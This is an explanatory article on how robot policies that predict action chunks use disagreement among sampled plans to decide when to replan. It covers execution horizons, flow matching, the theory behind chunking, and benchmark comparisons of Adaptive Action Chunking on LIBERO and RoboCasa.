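# How robot policies act on their own uncertainty by replanning sooner, choosing among sampled plans and changing speed

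## What can an uncertain robot policy change without stopping or calling for help?

A robot policy is a learned model that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Most policies for robot arms learn by imitation. People steer the arm through a task, often about fifty times, and a neural network learns to reproduce their motions from the camera images recorded during those runs. The larger policies are often vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a network pretrained on images and text and take a written instruction such as "pick up the cup". Policies trained by imitation now usually predict a short sequence of future actions at once. The robot carries out part of the sequence without using new camera images, and then the policy predicts again.

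The control software can adjust that loop's settings when a policy's predictions show signs of uncertainty. It can have the robot execute fewer predicted actions before predicting again, pick a different prediction, or slow the motion down. The robot keeps working without calling for help.

### Picking up a cup

Suppose an arm has to pick up a cup under the control of π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe how the model receives an observation, which consists of two or three camera images, the instruction and the arm's current joint angles. From this one observation it predicts 50 actions. Each action is a command for one tick of the control clock, such as a target position for every joint plus an open or closed gripper. The 50 actions together form an action chunk, and their number is the prediction horizon. An arm that takes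 20 commands per second would need 2.5 seconds to carry them all out, perhaps enough to reach the cup, close the gripper and begin the lift.

The arm executes only the first 16 of the 50 actions. This number is called the execution horizon, and here the 16 actions take 0.8 seconds. The software then discards the remaining 34, collects a new observation and runs the model again, which is called replanning. On robots that take 50 commands per second, Black and colleagues executed 25 of the 50 actions, or half a second of motion. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a VLA with 552 billion parameters, predicts 16 actions and executes eight in one common set of simulated tasks.

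During those 0.8 seconds the arm moves open-loop: no new observation influences its commands. If somebody nudges the cup 0.1 seconds after the cameras take their pictures, the gripper keeps heading for the old spot for another 0.7 seconds. Controllers inside the motors still correct the joints towards their commanded positions, but they receive no information about the cup. A closed-loop policy would use a new observation for every action. Chunking policies are open-loop within a chunk and closed-loop from one chunk to the next.

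Prediction also takes time. On a consumer graphics card, π0 needed 73 milliseconds per chunk with three cameras. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, define synchronous execution as finishing the selected actions and then waiting for the next prediction. Under asynchronous execution, the computer predicts the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes one such scheme, in which, if a prediction takes *d* control steps and the robot is to execute *s* actions from each chunk, the next prediction starts after *s* − *d* actions. At 50 commands per second, 73 milliseconds is about four steps, so with 25 actions per chunk the computation would begin after the 21st. The arm never pauses, but each new chunk is based on images that are already four steps old when it takes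 over, and its first action may not join smoothly onto the last action of the old chunk.

### Where action chunks came from

Two papers from the spring of 2023 made chunking standard. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap two-armed robot to do delicate work such as slotting a battery into a remote control. The difficulty was that errors compound. A small mistake takes the robot to a state slightly unlike anything in the demonstrations, where the policy makes a larger mistake, and so on. The demonstrations lasted 8 to 14 seconds at 50 commands per second, so a policy that picks one action at a time makes 400 to 700 decisions in a row. They had the policy predict many actions together as a chunk, a term from psychology for a group of actions performed as a unit. With chunks of 100 actions, one of the lengths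 they tried, the same task takes four to seven decisions.

Chunks also helped the policy handle pauses in demonstrations. When a demonstrator holds still, the recorded images are nearly identical, so a policy whose only input is the current image cannot determine when the pause should end. Zhao and colleagues used a type of neural network called a transformer and named their method Action Chunking with Transformers.

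*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) names and sets the prediction horizon and the execution horizon separately. The policy executes several actions from each prediction to keep its motion consistent over time, and replans before the chunk runs out to stay reactive to surprises.

### How noise becomes a plan

*Diffusion Policy* also introduced a way of producing chunks that is important for measuring uncertainty. The process starts with random numbers in the shape of a chunk, so a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each starts as 350 random values. A network then refines these values in several passes, guided by the observation, until they describe a sensible motion.

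π0 and most recent VLAs use a close relative of this method, flow matching. In training, the software mixes a demonstrated chunk *A* with random noise *ε* to give *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, where *τ* lies between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all demonstration). The network learns to output *A* − *ε*, the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. At run time there is no demonstration to aim at, so the process begins with fresh noise at *τ* = 0 and follows the learned direction in small steps:

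*A*(*τ* + *δ*) = *A*(*τ*) + *δ* · *v*(*A*(*τ*), *o*)

Here *o* is the observation, *v* the direction the network outputs and *δ* the step size. π0 takes ten steps of 0.1, and *ScaleVLA* takes four. The computer processes the images once per chunk and reuses the result at every step. For π0, processing the images and other observations takes 46 of the 73 milliseconds, so drawing several chunks from one observation can take much less time than running the whole policy several times.

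Different starting noise can produce a different chunk. In flow matching only the starting noise is random, while a basic diffusion policy also adds a little noise at each pass. Chi and colleagues gave the example of a robot that pushes a T-shaped block across a table. From one position the tool could pass the block on the left or on the right, and the policy had learned both routes, or modes. With the cup, one sample might go for the handle and the next for the rim.

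Some chunking policies produce no spread to measure. Action Chunking with Transformers also has a random variable but fixes it at zero when the robot runs, so one observation always yields the same chunk.

A policy that samples its plans may offer less variety than its design suggests, so close agreement among samples is poor evidence that only one good plan exists. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned the T-shaped block 180 degrees from its target, so that pushing it clockwise or counterclockwise would work equally well. Ten chunks sampled from a standard diffusion policy all went the same way round. They then trained ten policies with a mirrored copy of each demonstration in every training batch. On average, 97.6% of a policy's attempts still went in one direction, though that direction varied between policies. They attribute the collapse to the random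 pairing of noise with demonstrations, which makes noisy versions of the two motions overlap, so the network learns a blurred average response instead of two distinct ones.

### Why samples disagree

Suppose the software samples twenty chunks for the cup and they differ widely. Many methods summarise this variation as action entropy, a number that grows as the sampled actions for one future time step spread apart. The spread can have at least three causes, and action entropy alone can't distinguish between them.

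Some of the samples may aim for the handle and others for the rim because the demonstrators did both. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of left-handed and right-handed demonstrators. Either plan would work, but combining them is risky, as when the arm starts toward the handle and switches to the rim the next time it replans.

People also vary their movements for no reason. Zhao and colleagues point out that even a single demonstrator passing a piece of tape from one gripper to the other does it at a different point in the air each time, and that people vary more where precision matters less. A policy that imitates such data faithfully should scatter its samples most while the arm moves through free space, where scatter does the least harm. Some recordings are also faulty. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous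 Driving* (2025) attributes part of the sideways spread in a car's planned paths to noise in the training labels.

Samples may also scatter because the training data didn't cover the situation. If no demonstration contained a transparent cup, training has done little to determine what the network outputs when one appears. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and more demonstrations of the right kind reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation among valid methods or from careless demonstrations, remains however many recordings one collects. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) stress that the entropy of a single model cannot by design capture uncertainty about the model itself, although the two sometimes rise together.

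A more direct check is to compare several policies trained separately on the same demonstrations. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses such an ensemble, on the assumption that its members will agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. This approach requires training and running several models, while repeated sampling needs only the one already on the robot.

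A robot policy can act without visible hesitation in an unfamiliar scene. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the bottle of salad dressing that a simulated robot was supposed to pick up. The policy still moved the gripper to the usual place and closed it on empty air. A policy that replays a memorised motion like this could well produce similar samples, in which case a measure based on their spread would miss the problem.

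### Three settings, and the alternative of an alarm

Most of the research concerns the execution horizon. In an example from *VLA Knows Its Limits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reaching for a coffee carafe favours a long horizon and smooth motion, while pouring from it favours a short one. Adaptive methods choose a new horizon for each chunk. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples several chunks in parallel and derives the horizon from their action entropy. *VLA Knows Its Limits* derives it from the network's attention weights, which measure how strongly each predicted action draws on the other actions and on the input.

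The policy can also change which chunk the robot executes. The method of Liu and colleagues samples many candidate chunks at every time step and favours those close to the previously selected chunk, as well as those that resemble a stronger policy's output and differ from a weaker one's.

A policy can also change speed without changing its plan, by running the same chunk of actions at a different rate. Li and colleagues ran chunks at 20 and 30 commands per second on a robot picking cubes off a conveyor belt. If the actions are target positions, a lower rate moves the robot along the same path more slowly, but it also lengthens the time between observations. Sixteen actions last 0.8 seconds at 20 commands per second and 1.6 seconds at 10, so a robot that halves its rate without shortening its execution horizon goes twice as long without a new image.

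Uncertainty estimates can also trigger an alarm. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect failures while the robot is running. Keller and colleagues hand the most uncertain starting situations to a stronger policy, which stands in for a human helper. Such systems need a threshold and someone or something able to respond when the uncertainty crosses it. A false alarm interrupts the work, while a needlessly short chunk adds only one prediction and one join between chunks, so the robot can adjust silently on evidence too weak to justify calling a person. However, its next actions still come from the same policy. If that policy has no workable plan for a transparent cup, twenty samples are unlikely to contain one, and nobody learns that the robot was in difficulty.

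### The test suites

Researchers test these methods mostly in simulation, on a few public collections of tasks. They report the share of rollouts that succeed, where a rollout is a single attempt that ends in success, failure or a time limit.

*LIBERO* is the most common test suite. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study robots that learn one task after another, and it has 130 household tasks, each with written instructions and 50 human demonstrations. Papers on VLAs generally report results on four groups of ten tasks. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the aim, and Long has tasks that take more steps. The test scenes differ from the training scenes only by small shifts in the objects' starting positions. LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes to objects, starting positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings.

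*RoboCasa* (2024) simulates 120 kitchen scenes with more than 2,500 objects and defines 100 tasks. Many papers use only 24 of these tasks, which cover basic skills such as opening a drawer or turning a knob. *Towards Fusing Point Cloud and Visual Representations for Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that there are 25 basic skills and that it leaves out navigation. Its successor, *RoboCasa365* (2026), extends RoboCasa to 365 everyday tasks. The fourth recurring name is robomimic, an older benchmark for manipulation policies that learn from recorded demonstrations.

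On all of these suites, the natural comparison for an adaptive method is a fixed-horizon baseline, the same policy run with one constant execution horizon. The constant varies a good deal; Liang and colleagues list 16 for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on RoboCasa and 10 for SmolVLA, a small open model, on LIBERO. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers usually choose this value by rule of thumb or by trying many values. A default is much easier for an adaptive method to beat than the best of many values.

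## Why does it matter how many actions are executed before replanning?

Liang and colleagues ran NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa. The model predicts 16 actions at a time. Between runs, the researchers changed only the execution horizon, which is the number of actions the robot executes before replanning, and they tested five constant values. The robot succeeded in 47.0% of rollouts when it replanned after every two actions, 61.2% when it replanned after every eight, and 59.7% when it executed all 16.

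| Success (%) by number of actions executed | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 tasks | 47.0 | 56.2 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 59.7 |
| Picking and placing (10 tasks) | 29.6 | 37.9 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| Doors and drawers (6) | 57.0 | 71.3 | 80.3 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| Knobs and taps (5) | 59.4 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| Buttons (3) | 64.7 | 78.7 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 80.3 |

The rise between two actions and eight is much better established than the fall between eight and 16. Each overall average comes from 2,400 rollouts, so its standard error is about one percentage point. The 14-point gain is far too large to be chance, but the 1.5-point loss could be. The fall is clearer on LIBERO's Long tasks, where GR00T dropped from 93.4% at eight actions to 88.8% at 16.

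The drop in success from executing more actions before replanning is clear when chunks are longer. Wang and colleagues tested π0.5, the successor to π0, in a version that predicts 50 actions. On the Long tasks, it succeeded in 91.2% of rollouts when the robot executed ten actions before replanning and in 68.6% when it executed all 50. With a version trained to predict only ten actions, success on the same tasks rose steadily, from 76.0% when the robot executed two actions to 90.4% when it executed all ten.

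On a real arm, performance varied irregularly with the number of actions executed before replanning. Wang and colleagues ran ten attempts per setting and scored each by how many of four stages the robot completed, from reaching the object to placing it. For putting a Rubik's cube into a bowl, the average score was 76.0% at five actions, 97.5% at ten and 58.5% at 50. For putting the cube on a plate, it was 0% at five, 81.5% at ten, 54.0% at 20 and 81.5% again at 40.

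The best fixed number of actions to execute before replanning also varies across tasks and studies. For the 50-action version of π0.5, it was 5 on LIBERO's Spatial tasks and 15 on Goal and Long. For GR00T on Long, Wang and colleagues got their best result with 16 actions and Liang and colleagues with 8, but the two groups used separately fine-tuned copies of the model.

### What each policy has to guess

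Liu and colleagues explain the peak by comparing the information behind an action in two policies that differ only in their execution horizons, *h* and *h* + *d*. They look at the last action of each chunk, where each policy has gone longest without a new observation. The short-horizon policy uses more recent states to choose this action. The long-horizon policy lacks those states, but its chunk began earlier, so its action draws on older states and on more of the preceding actions.

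Recent states matter if somebody has just nudged the cup, and older information matters when a demonstrator was following a plan that the current image does not show, such as going round an obstacle on the left or pausing for five steps before lifting.

Let Δ be the expected error of the best possible long-horizon policy minus that of the best possible short-horizon policy, both measured against what the demonstrator would have done. A positive Δ means that the short horizon is better. Liu and colleagues prove that

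*α*<sub>f</sub> − *ε*<sub>b</sub>(1 − *B*) ≤ Δ ≤ *ε*<sub>f</sub>(1 − *F*) − *α*<sub>b</sub>

Here *α*<sub>f</sub> is the value of the recent states to the short-horizon policy, and *α*<sub>b</sub> is the value of the older information to the long-horizon policy. Each policy must guess what it lacks. The maximum loss from a wrong guess is *ε*<sub>f</sub> for the long-horizon policy, which guesses forward to the recent states, and *ε*<sub>b</sub> for the short-horizon policy, which guesses back to the older ones.

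*F* and *B* measure how likely those guesses are to be right. *F* is the product of one factor, *P*<sub>f</sub>(*P*<sub>f</sub> + *δ*<sub>f</sub>), for each missing recent state. *P*<sub>f</sub> is the probability that the world moves to the state it would reach without randomness, and *δ*<sub>f</sub> is the error in the policy's implicit estimate of that probability. *B* has the same form for guesses backward in time. Guessing forward is usually easier because the policy has the action that connects one state to the next.

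If the world has no randomness and the policy predicts it accurately, *F* is 1 and the right-hand side becomes −*α*<sub>b</sub>, so the long horizon does better whenever the older information has any value. In a noisy world, *F* is small and the right-hand side no longer guarantees that the long horizon does better. If the distant past also has little bearing on the next action, *ε*<sub>b</sub> is close to zero, the left-hand side is close to *α*<sub>f</sub>, and the short horizon does better. When hidden plans and surprises both matter, the left-hand side can be negative while the right-hand side is positive, and the inequality doesn't determine which horizon is better.

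Liu and colleagues checked this in a toy world of eleven positions in a row. The demonstrator steps from one end to the other but waits in the middle until it has spent five steps there. The researchers trained policies with horizons from 1 to 10 and compared their waiting with the demonstrator's. When every step forward succeeded, a horizon of 10 reproduced the waiting exactly. When steps failed 20% of the time, the best horizon was 5, and at 40% it was 1.

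The same reversal appeared when a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block. Without added noise, the policy succeeded in 64.0% of rollouts when it executed its action chunks open-loop and in 48.9% when it replanned at every step. When Liu and colleagues added moderate noise to the executed actions, open-loop execution succeeded in 26.9% of rollouts and replanning at every step succeeded in 38.3%.

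### Putting a price on each choice

The inequality compares two horizons at a single action. Wang and colleagues, whose AutoHorizon method reads the horizon off the network's attention weights, add up costs over a whole rollout instead. Suppose the robot executes *L* actions in all, *e* from each chunk. It then uses *L*/*e* chunks. Every switch from one chunk to the next costs a fixed amount *c*, because the new chunk may not continue what the old one began. Within a chunk, the robot's path also diverges from the demonstrator's, at a cost that Wang and colleagues take to be *k e* ln *e*. Multiplying both costs by the number of chunks and dividing by *L* gives the cost per action:

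Loss(*e*)/*L* = *c*/*e* + *k* ln *e*

This leaves out a small constant, because there is one fewer switch than chunks. The first term falls as chunks grow longer and the second rises. The slope is −*c*/*e*² + *k*/*e*, or (*ke* − *c*)/*e*², which is negative when *e* is below *c*/*k* and positive when it is above, so the cost has a single minimum at *e* = *c*/*k*. In practice, *e* must also be a whole number no larger than the prediction horizon.

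With *c* = 2 and *k* = 0.1, the cost per action is lowest at *e* = 20, where it is 0.40. It is 0.56 at *e* = 5 and 0.43 at *e* = 50. The curve is steeper on the short side, so halving the best horizon to 10 raises the cost about as much as extending it to 50. GR00T's results on RoboCasa have a similar shape, changing steeply at short horizons and gently at long ones. The formula also fits the version of π0.5 that predicts only ten actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy models such short stretches so accurately that *k* is close to zero, which makes it best to execute the whole chunk.

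The proof that a best horizon exists depends on its assumptions, and so does the location of the minimum. If divergence within a chunk grew in proportion to its length, as *ke*, the cost per action would be *c*/*e* + *k*, which keeps falling as *e* grows, so the longest chunk would always be best. If the cost of a switch instead grew in proportion to the time since the last observation, the first term would be constant and replanning after every action would be best. Wang and colleagues offer the result only as an existence proof and do not use it to design their method. Nobody has measured *c* and *k* for a robot in their experiments, so the formula cannot predict where a given curve will peak.

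### When the world absorbs mistakes

In these accounts, short horizons hurt performance because the policy loses track of a plan or joins its chunks badly. Replanning at every step should then do little harm to a policy copying a demonstrator with no hidden plan. If the right action depends only on the current state, older information adds nothing and both *α*<sub>b</sub> and *ε*<sub>b</sub> are zero, so the inequality gives the long horizon no advantage in a predictable world.

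*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly that case. The demonstrator was a neural network that always chose the same action in the same state, and the learner received the full simulation state instead of images. On Tool Hang, a difficult assembly task from robomimic, executing slightly longer chunks still raised success sharply. Predicting longer chunks without executing more actions from each one made much less difference.

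Their explanation starts with the physics. They call a system stable if the effects of a mistake fade. Run it twice, with states *x* and *x*′ and actions *u* and *u*′, and the gap between the runs must satisfy

‖*x*<sub>t</sub> − *x*′<sub>t</sub>‖ ≤ *C* *ρ*<sup>t−1</sup> ‖*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*′<sub>1</sub>‖ + *C* Σ *ρ*<sup>t−1−j</sup> ‖*u*<sub>j</sub> − *u*′<sub>j</sub>‖

where the sum runs over the earlier steps *j*, *C* is at least 1 and *ρ* lies between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.8, an error's contribution shrinks to about a tenth of its initial size after ten further steps. Many robot arms behave roughly like this when the actions are target positions, since a fast controller in the arm keeps pulling it towards the commanded position.

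A learned policy can undermine this stability because its errors compound. If it responds to a new observation at every step, it can add error faster than the physics removes it. While executing a chunk of actions, the policy cannot respond to new observations, so the old error has time to fade.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the total deviation from the demonstrator is at most a constant times the policy's error on the demonstrator's own states, however long the task lasts. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants, and longer chunks bring little further benefit. Only executed actions count towards this length, so predicting 16 actions and executing one does not provide the guarantee.

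The proof assumes that the physical system dampens errors and that the learned policy would be stable under the dynamics it implicitly predicts. When errors instead grow on their own, acting without new observations makes them worse. Chunking badly hurt performance in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

### Old observations can work as well as chunks

Executing a chunk commits the robot to several actions in a row, but it also makes the robot act on an old observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects by training diffusion policies to predict 20 actions and running the same networks in different ways. In single-step mode, the robot executed only the first action before replanning, while in chunked mode it executed ten. A delayed policy made a new prediction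 at every step, but from an observation a fixed number of steps old. With a delay of five, for example, it used the sixth action of the chunk predicted from the image five steps earlier.

| Success (%) | LIBERO-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Chunks of ten | 89.2 | 75.2 |
| Fixed delay | 94.0 | 51.6 |
| Random delay of 0 to 9 steps | 93.6 | 71.8 |

On the 90 tasks in LIBERO-90, a policy that acted on an older image did better than both a policy that acted on the current image and one that executed chunks of actions. This counts against the idea that chunks work by reducing the number of decisions, since the policy using older images still makes a new decision at every step.

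Pauses in the demonstrations explain part of the result. In one task, opening the bottom drawer of a cabinet, the demonstrators stopped for several steps when the gripper reached the handle. At that point the prediction error jumped for the single-step policy but not for the delayed one. Across LIBERO-90, an observation ten steps old predicted the demonstrator's next action better than the current observation did. But chunking did not consistently improve success most on the tasks where old observations improved prediction most. On several tasks the single-step policy predicted the demonstrations about as well but still failed much more often.

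Lazzati and colleagues also tested consistency directly. They let the robot act on one observation for ten steps, as in ordinary chunking, but took each action from a separately sampled chunk, so the actions no longer belonged to a single plan. Success on Tool Hang stayed at 75.2%, and on LIBERO-90 it rose from 89.2% to 93.5%.

That seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but the policies in this test rarely offered distinct plans for the same observation. Ten separate samples would then mostly agree, so mixing them would do little harm. The test shows that policies like these don't need a shared plan, but not what happens when half the samples go left of an obstacle and half go right. Consistency also mattered more at higher command rates. The main experiments ran at 15 to 20 commands per second. At 50 to 60, delayed policies performed worse than chunked ones, and performance improved considerably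 when Lazzati and colleagues treated each run of five commands as a single action.

### How a small error can grow a millionfold

Lazzati and colleagues construct a worst case to explain why an old observation might be safer. A demonstrator walks straight ahead, one unit per step. The learner does the same but also steps sideways by a small amount *ε* plus its current distance from the demonstrator's path. On the path its error is only *ε*, so it looks accurate on the demonstrations. Off the path, each new observation makes it drift faster. Its distance is *ε* after one step, then 3*ε*, then 7*ε*, and (2<sup>H</sup> − 1)*ε* after *H* steps.

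Now let the learner observe its position only once every *k* steps. If it begins a chunk at distance *D*, it moves sideways by *D* + *ε* at each of the next *k* steps, so the chunk ends at (*k* + 1)*D* + *kε*. Repeating this for *H*/*k* chunks multiplies the original error by roughly

(*k* + 1)<sup>H/k</sup>

For a task of 20 steps, the factor is about a million when *k* = 1, 1,296 when *k* = 5 and 121 when *k* = 10. Lazzati and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form for both chunked and delayed policies, provided that the physics and the policies respond smoothly and do not magnify differences by themselves. Both kinds of policy react to a state from before the latest errors accumulated.

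The millionfold figure shows how badly frequent feedback can go wrong, but it doesn't estimate what happens on a typical robot, because the example was deliberately built around a learner that steers away from the path. A learner that steered back would benefit from observing more often. The error also grows much more slowly when actions are absolute target positions, since each command then largely replaces the previous position instead of adding to it. It then grows on the order of *H*² for a single-step policy and *H*²/*k* for a chunked one, so chunks of ten would reduce it about tenfold.

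### A chunk as a committee

The bound treats chunks and delays alike, so it cannot explain the results on Tool Hang, where chunks succeeded in 75.2% of rollouts and the best fixed delay in 51.6%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call implicit ensembling. A network trained to predict chunks learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the one before it, and from earlier ones. The errors in these predictions partly differ, as they do among the members of an ensemble. A fixed delay uses only one of these predictions, while a chunk uses each in turn.

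If so, a robot should get the benefit without executing chunks at all. Lazzati and colleagues had it choose a delay at random at every step, which raised success on Tool Hang to 71.8%, close to the chunked result. Averaging the ten predictions into one action, instead of choosing among them, gave only 42.2%. In three tasks on a real arm, such as taking bread out of a toaster, random delays matched or exceeded chunking over 50 attempts per task.

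A true ensemble, which chose at random among five separately trained networks, did better still, with 87.6% success on Tool Hang. This suggests that a longer execution horizon helps partly by protecting against mistakes particular to one prediction, and a robot could also get that protection in other ways.

### The price of looking again

Zhang et al. and Lazzati et al. disagree about whether the robot needs to execute actions open-loop, but both find it risky to give an imperfect policy fresh observations too often. A new image shows the latest position of the cup, but it also shows the latest effects of the robot's own errors, so it tends to lie further from the training data than an image taken a few steps earlier. Replanning sooner is therefore risky even when computation is not a constraint and the chunks join smoothly.

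The size of that risk depends on the policy. In the LIBERO experiments of Lazzati and colleagues, executing chunks of ten actions beat single-step execution by 39 percentage points with ten demonstrations per task, by 31 with 25 and by 20 with 50. With more data, the policy presumably reached fewer states that the demonstrations didn't cover. On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, π0.5 scored 96.7% with single steps and 97.8% with chunks of ten, while the group's own smaller policies scored 58.1% and 91.6%. Lazzati and colleagues suspect that π0.5's gap is small partly because pauses were removed from its training data.

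Whether an uncertain policy should replan sooner therefore depends on why it is uncertain. If its predictions vary because a cup may be about to move, a new image will show whether it has moved. If they vary because the arm has drifted somewhere unfamiliar, the next image will probably be unfamiliar too, and replanning sooner makes the policy react to such images more often.

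## Can disagreement among sampled plans show how long to trust one?

Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC), Liang and colleagues' method, has the policy predict 20 action chunks from the same observation and measures how much they differ at each future step. The robot executes actions up to the point where the disagreement rises most sharply, then replans. AAC needs no retraining and works with any policy that turns random noise into chunks.

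### From twenty chunks to one number

Each action of a typical one-armed robot has three parts: a shift of the gripper in three directions, a rotation about three axes, and a command to open or close. For every future step, AAC calculates an entropy for each part and adds the three entropies.

For the shift, the software takes the 20 samples for that step and calculates their covariance matrix Σ. This 3 × 3 table holds the variance along each direction and the extent to which the directions vary together. AAC then treats the samples as a Gaussian cloud, whose entropy is

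*E* = ½ ln[(2π*e*)³ det Σ]

The determinant, det Σ, grows with the volume of the cloud, so widely scattered samples give a high entropy. The same formula applies to the rotation. The gripper has only two states, so its entropy depends on the share *p* of the samples that close it:

*E* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is zero when all 20 samples agree, and it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when ten close the gripper and ten open it.

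AAC next averages the entropies over the first action, the first two actions, the first three, and so on. If *Ē*<sub>h</sub> is the average over the first *h* actions, the robot executes the number of actions for which *Ē*<sub>h+1</sub> − *Ē*<sub>h</sub> is largest. It stops just before the action that would raise the average most. Here is an example with five future steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
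|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of this action | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Average up to this action | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Rise in the average if the next action is added | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |

The largest rise, 0.6, comes from adding the fourth action, so the robot executes three actions and replans.

A second rule keeps the robot from replanning when it has barely moved. Liang and colleagues add up the size of the predicted shift, the size of the predicted rotation, and 1 if the gripper opens or closes. The robot must execute enough actions for this sum to exceed 3. If that takes four actions in the example, the robot executes four, even if the entropy rises sharply after the third. Small movements take more actions to reach the threshold, so the minimum is longest when the predicted motion is slow. Li and colleagues, who tested AAC on objects moving along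 a conveyor belt, used the same rule and the same number of samples.

The 20 samples determine how many actions the robot executes, but they need not affect which chunk it follows. When Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted AAC to a two-armed robot in *PACE*, the robot always executed actions from the first chunk sampled.

### The overall level of uncertainty cancels out

The formula in AAC doesn't match the intuition Liang and colleagues use to motivate the method, which is that a policy should execute fewer actions when it is uncertain and more when it is confident.

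Add 5 to every entropy in the example. The entropies become 6.0, 6.2, 6.4, 8.6 and 8.8, and the averages become 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.8 and 7.2. The rises are still 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, so the robot again executes three actions. The same happens with any constant *c*, because it enters every average in full and disappears from the differences:

(*Ē*<sub>h+1</sub> + *c*) − (*Ē*<sub>h</sub> + *c*) = *Ē*<sub>h+1</sub> − *Ē*<sub>h</sub>

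Such a constant represents a uniform change in how widely the samples scatter. If they scatter *k* times as widely at every step, each determinant grows by a factor of *k*<sup>6</sup>, which adds 3 ln *k* to the entropy of the shift and another 3 ln *k* to that of the rotation. Adding 5 therefore corresponds to shifts and rotations that scatter 2.3 times as widely. Scattering ten times as widely would add 13.8 at every step without moving the cut.

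The rule can even make the robot replan sooner when its policy is more certain, which is the opposite of what the intuition suggests. Suppose that one policy has entropies of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another has 8, 8, 8, 8 and 8.5. The first policy is more certain at every step, but its average entropy doubles when the second action is added, so the robot replans after one action. The second policy's average stays at 8 until the last action raises it to 8.1, so the robot executes four actions. Only the minimum amount of movement, which doesn't depend on entropy, could change this.

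Rewriting the difference shows which rises matter most:

*Ē*<sub>h+1</sub> − *Ē*<sub>h</sub> = (*E*<sub>h+1</sub> − *Ē*<sub>h</sub>)/(*h* + 1)

The numerator is the gap between the next action's entropy and the average entropy of the actions before it. This gap is divided by *h* + 1, so a gap after the first action counts eight times as much as an equal gap after the fifteenth. If entropy grows by the same amount at every step, the results of the division are all equal, and where the robot stops depends on chance variation among the 20 samples.

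AAC can still produce sensible horizons. On a LIBERO task in which the robot moves a black bowl to a plate, Liang and colleagues found long horizons while the gripper moved towards the bowl, short ones around the grasp, and long ones again while it carried the bowl. The level of uncertainty can't explain this pattern directly, since it cancels out. The horizons may shorten because samples taken just before a grasp agree on the next few movements, then diverge over when to close the gripper or how to lift the bowl. A rule based on the level might have done worse, since a policy that imitates people may scatter its samples least near contact, where the robot most needs a new image.

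Using only relative changes also avoids the need for a threshold. In *GeoAAC*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a different measure of reliability but also set the horizon from its relative growth within the chunk. They explain that the measure's absolute size varies across tasks and observations, which makes a fixed threshold hard to calibrate.

### AAC against the default and the best constant

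Liang and colleagues compared AAC with the five constant horizons from their tests of GR00T N1.5.

| Success (%) | Default of 16 actions | Best constant (8 actions) | AAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 59.7 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| LIBERO, 40 tasks | 94.1 | 94.7 | 95.0 |

Changing the constant horizon from 16 to 8 would have produced about two thirds of AAC's gain over the default on both test suites. AAC's advantage over a constant horizon of 8 is 0.8 points on RoboCasa and 0.3 on LIBERO. In four of the eight task groups, at least one constant horizon did better than AAC. On LIBERO's Goal tasks, for instance, the robot succeeded in 96.8% of rollouts with the default horizon and in 94.2% with AAC.

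Results vary more on individual tasks. Liang and colleagues report that AAC opened a single door in 73% of rollouts, compared with 62% for the best constant. AAC turned off a microwave in 83% of rollouts, but executing four actions at a time succeeded in 96%. AAC beat all five constants on five of the 24 RoboCasa tasks. Picking the best constant for each task after seeing the results would have given an average success rate of 64.8%. Luck inflates that figure, but it suggests that AAC could be improved.

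With π0.5, AAC raised success from 97.0% to 97.9% on LIBERO, and from 30.9% to 34.8% on the LIBERO-PRO tasks where objects are moved from their usual positions. With GR00T on a real arm, it raised average success from 67% to 82% over 20 attempts per task. The tasks were picking up a banana, pressing an emergency button, and putting a toy in a drawer and closing it. The real-arm tests didn't compare AAC with a shorter fixed horizon, so they can't show how much of the gain came from adapting the horizon and how much from shortening it.

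More samples helped a little on LIBERO. GR00T succeeded in 94.7% of rollouts with five samples, 95.0% with 20 and 95.5% with 40, although its success rate with ten was 94.4%.

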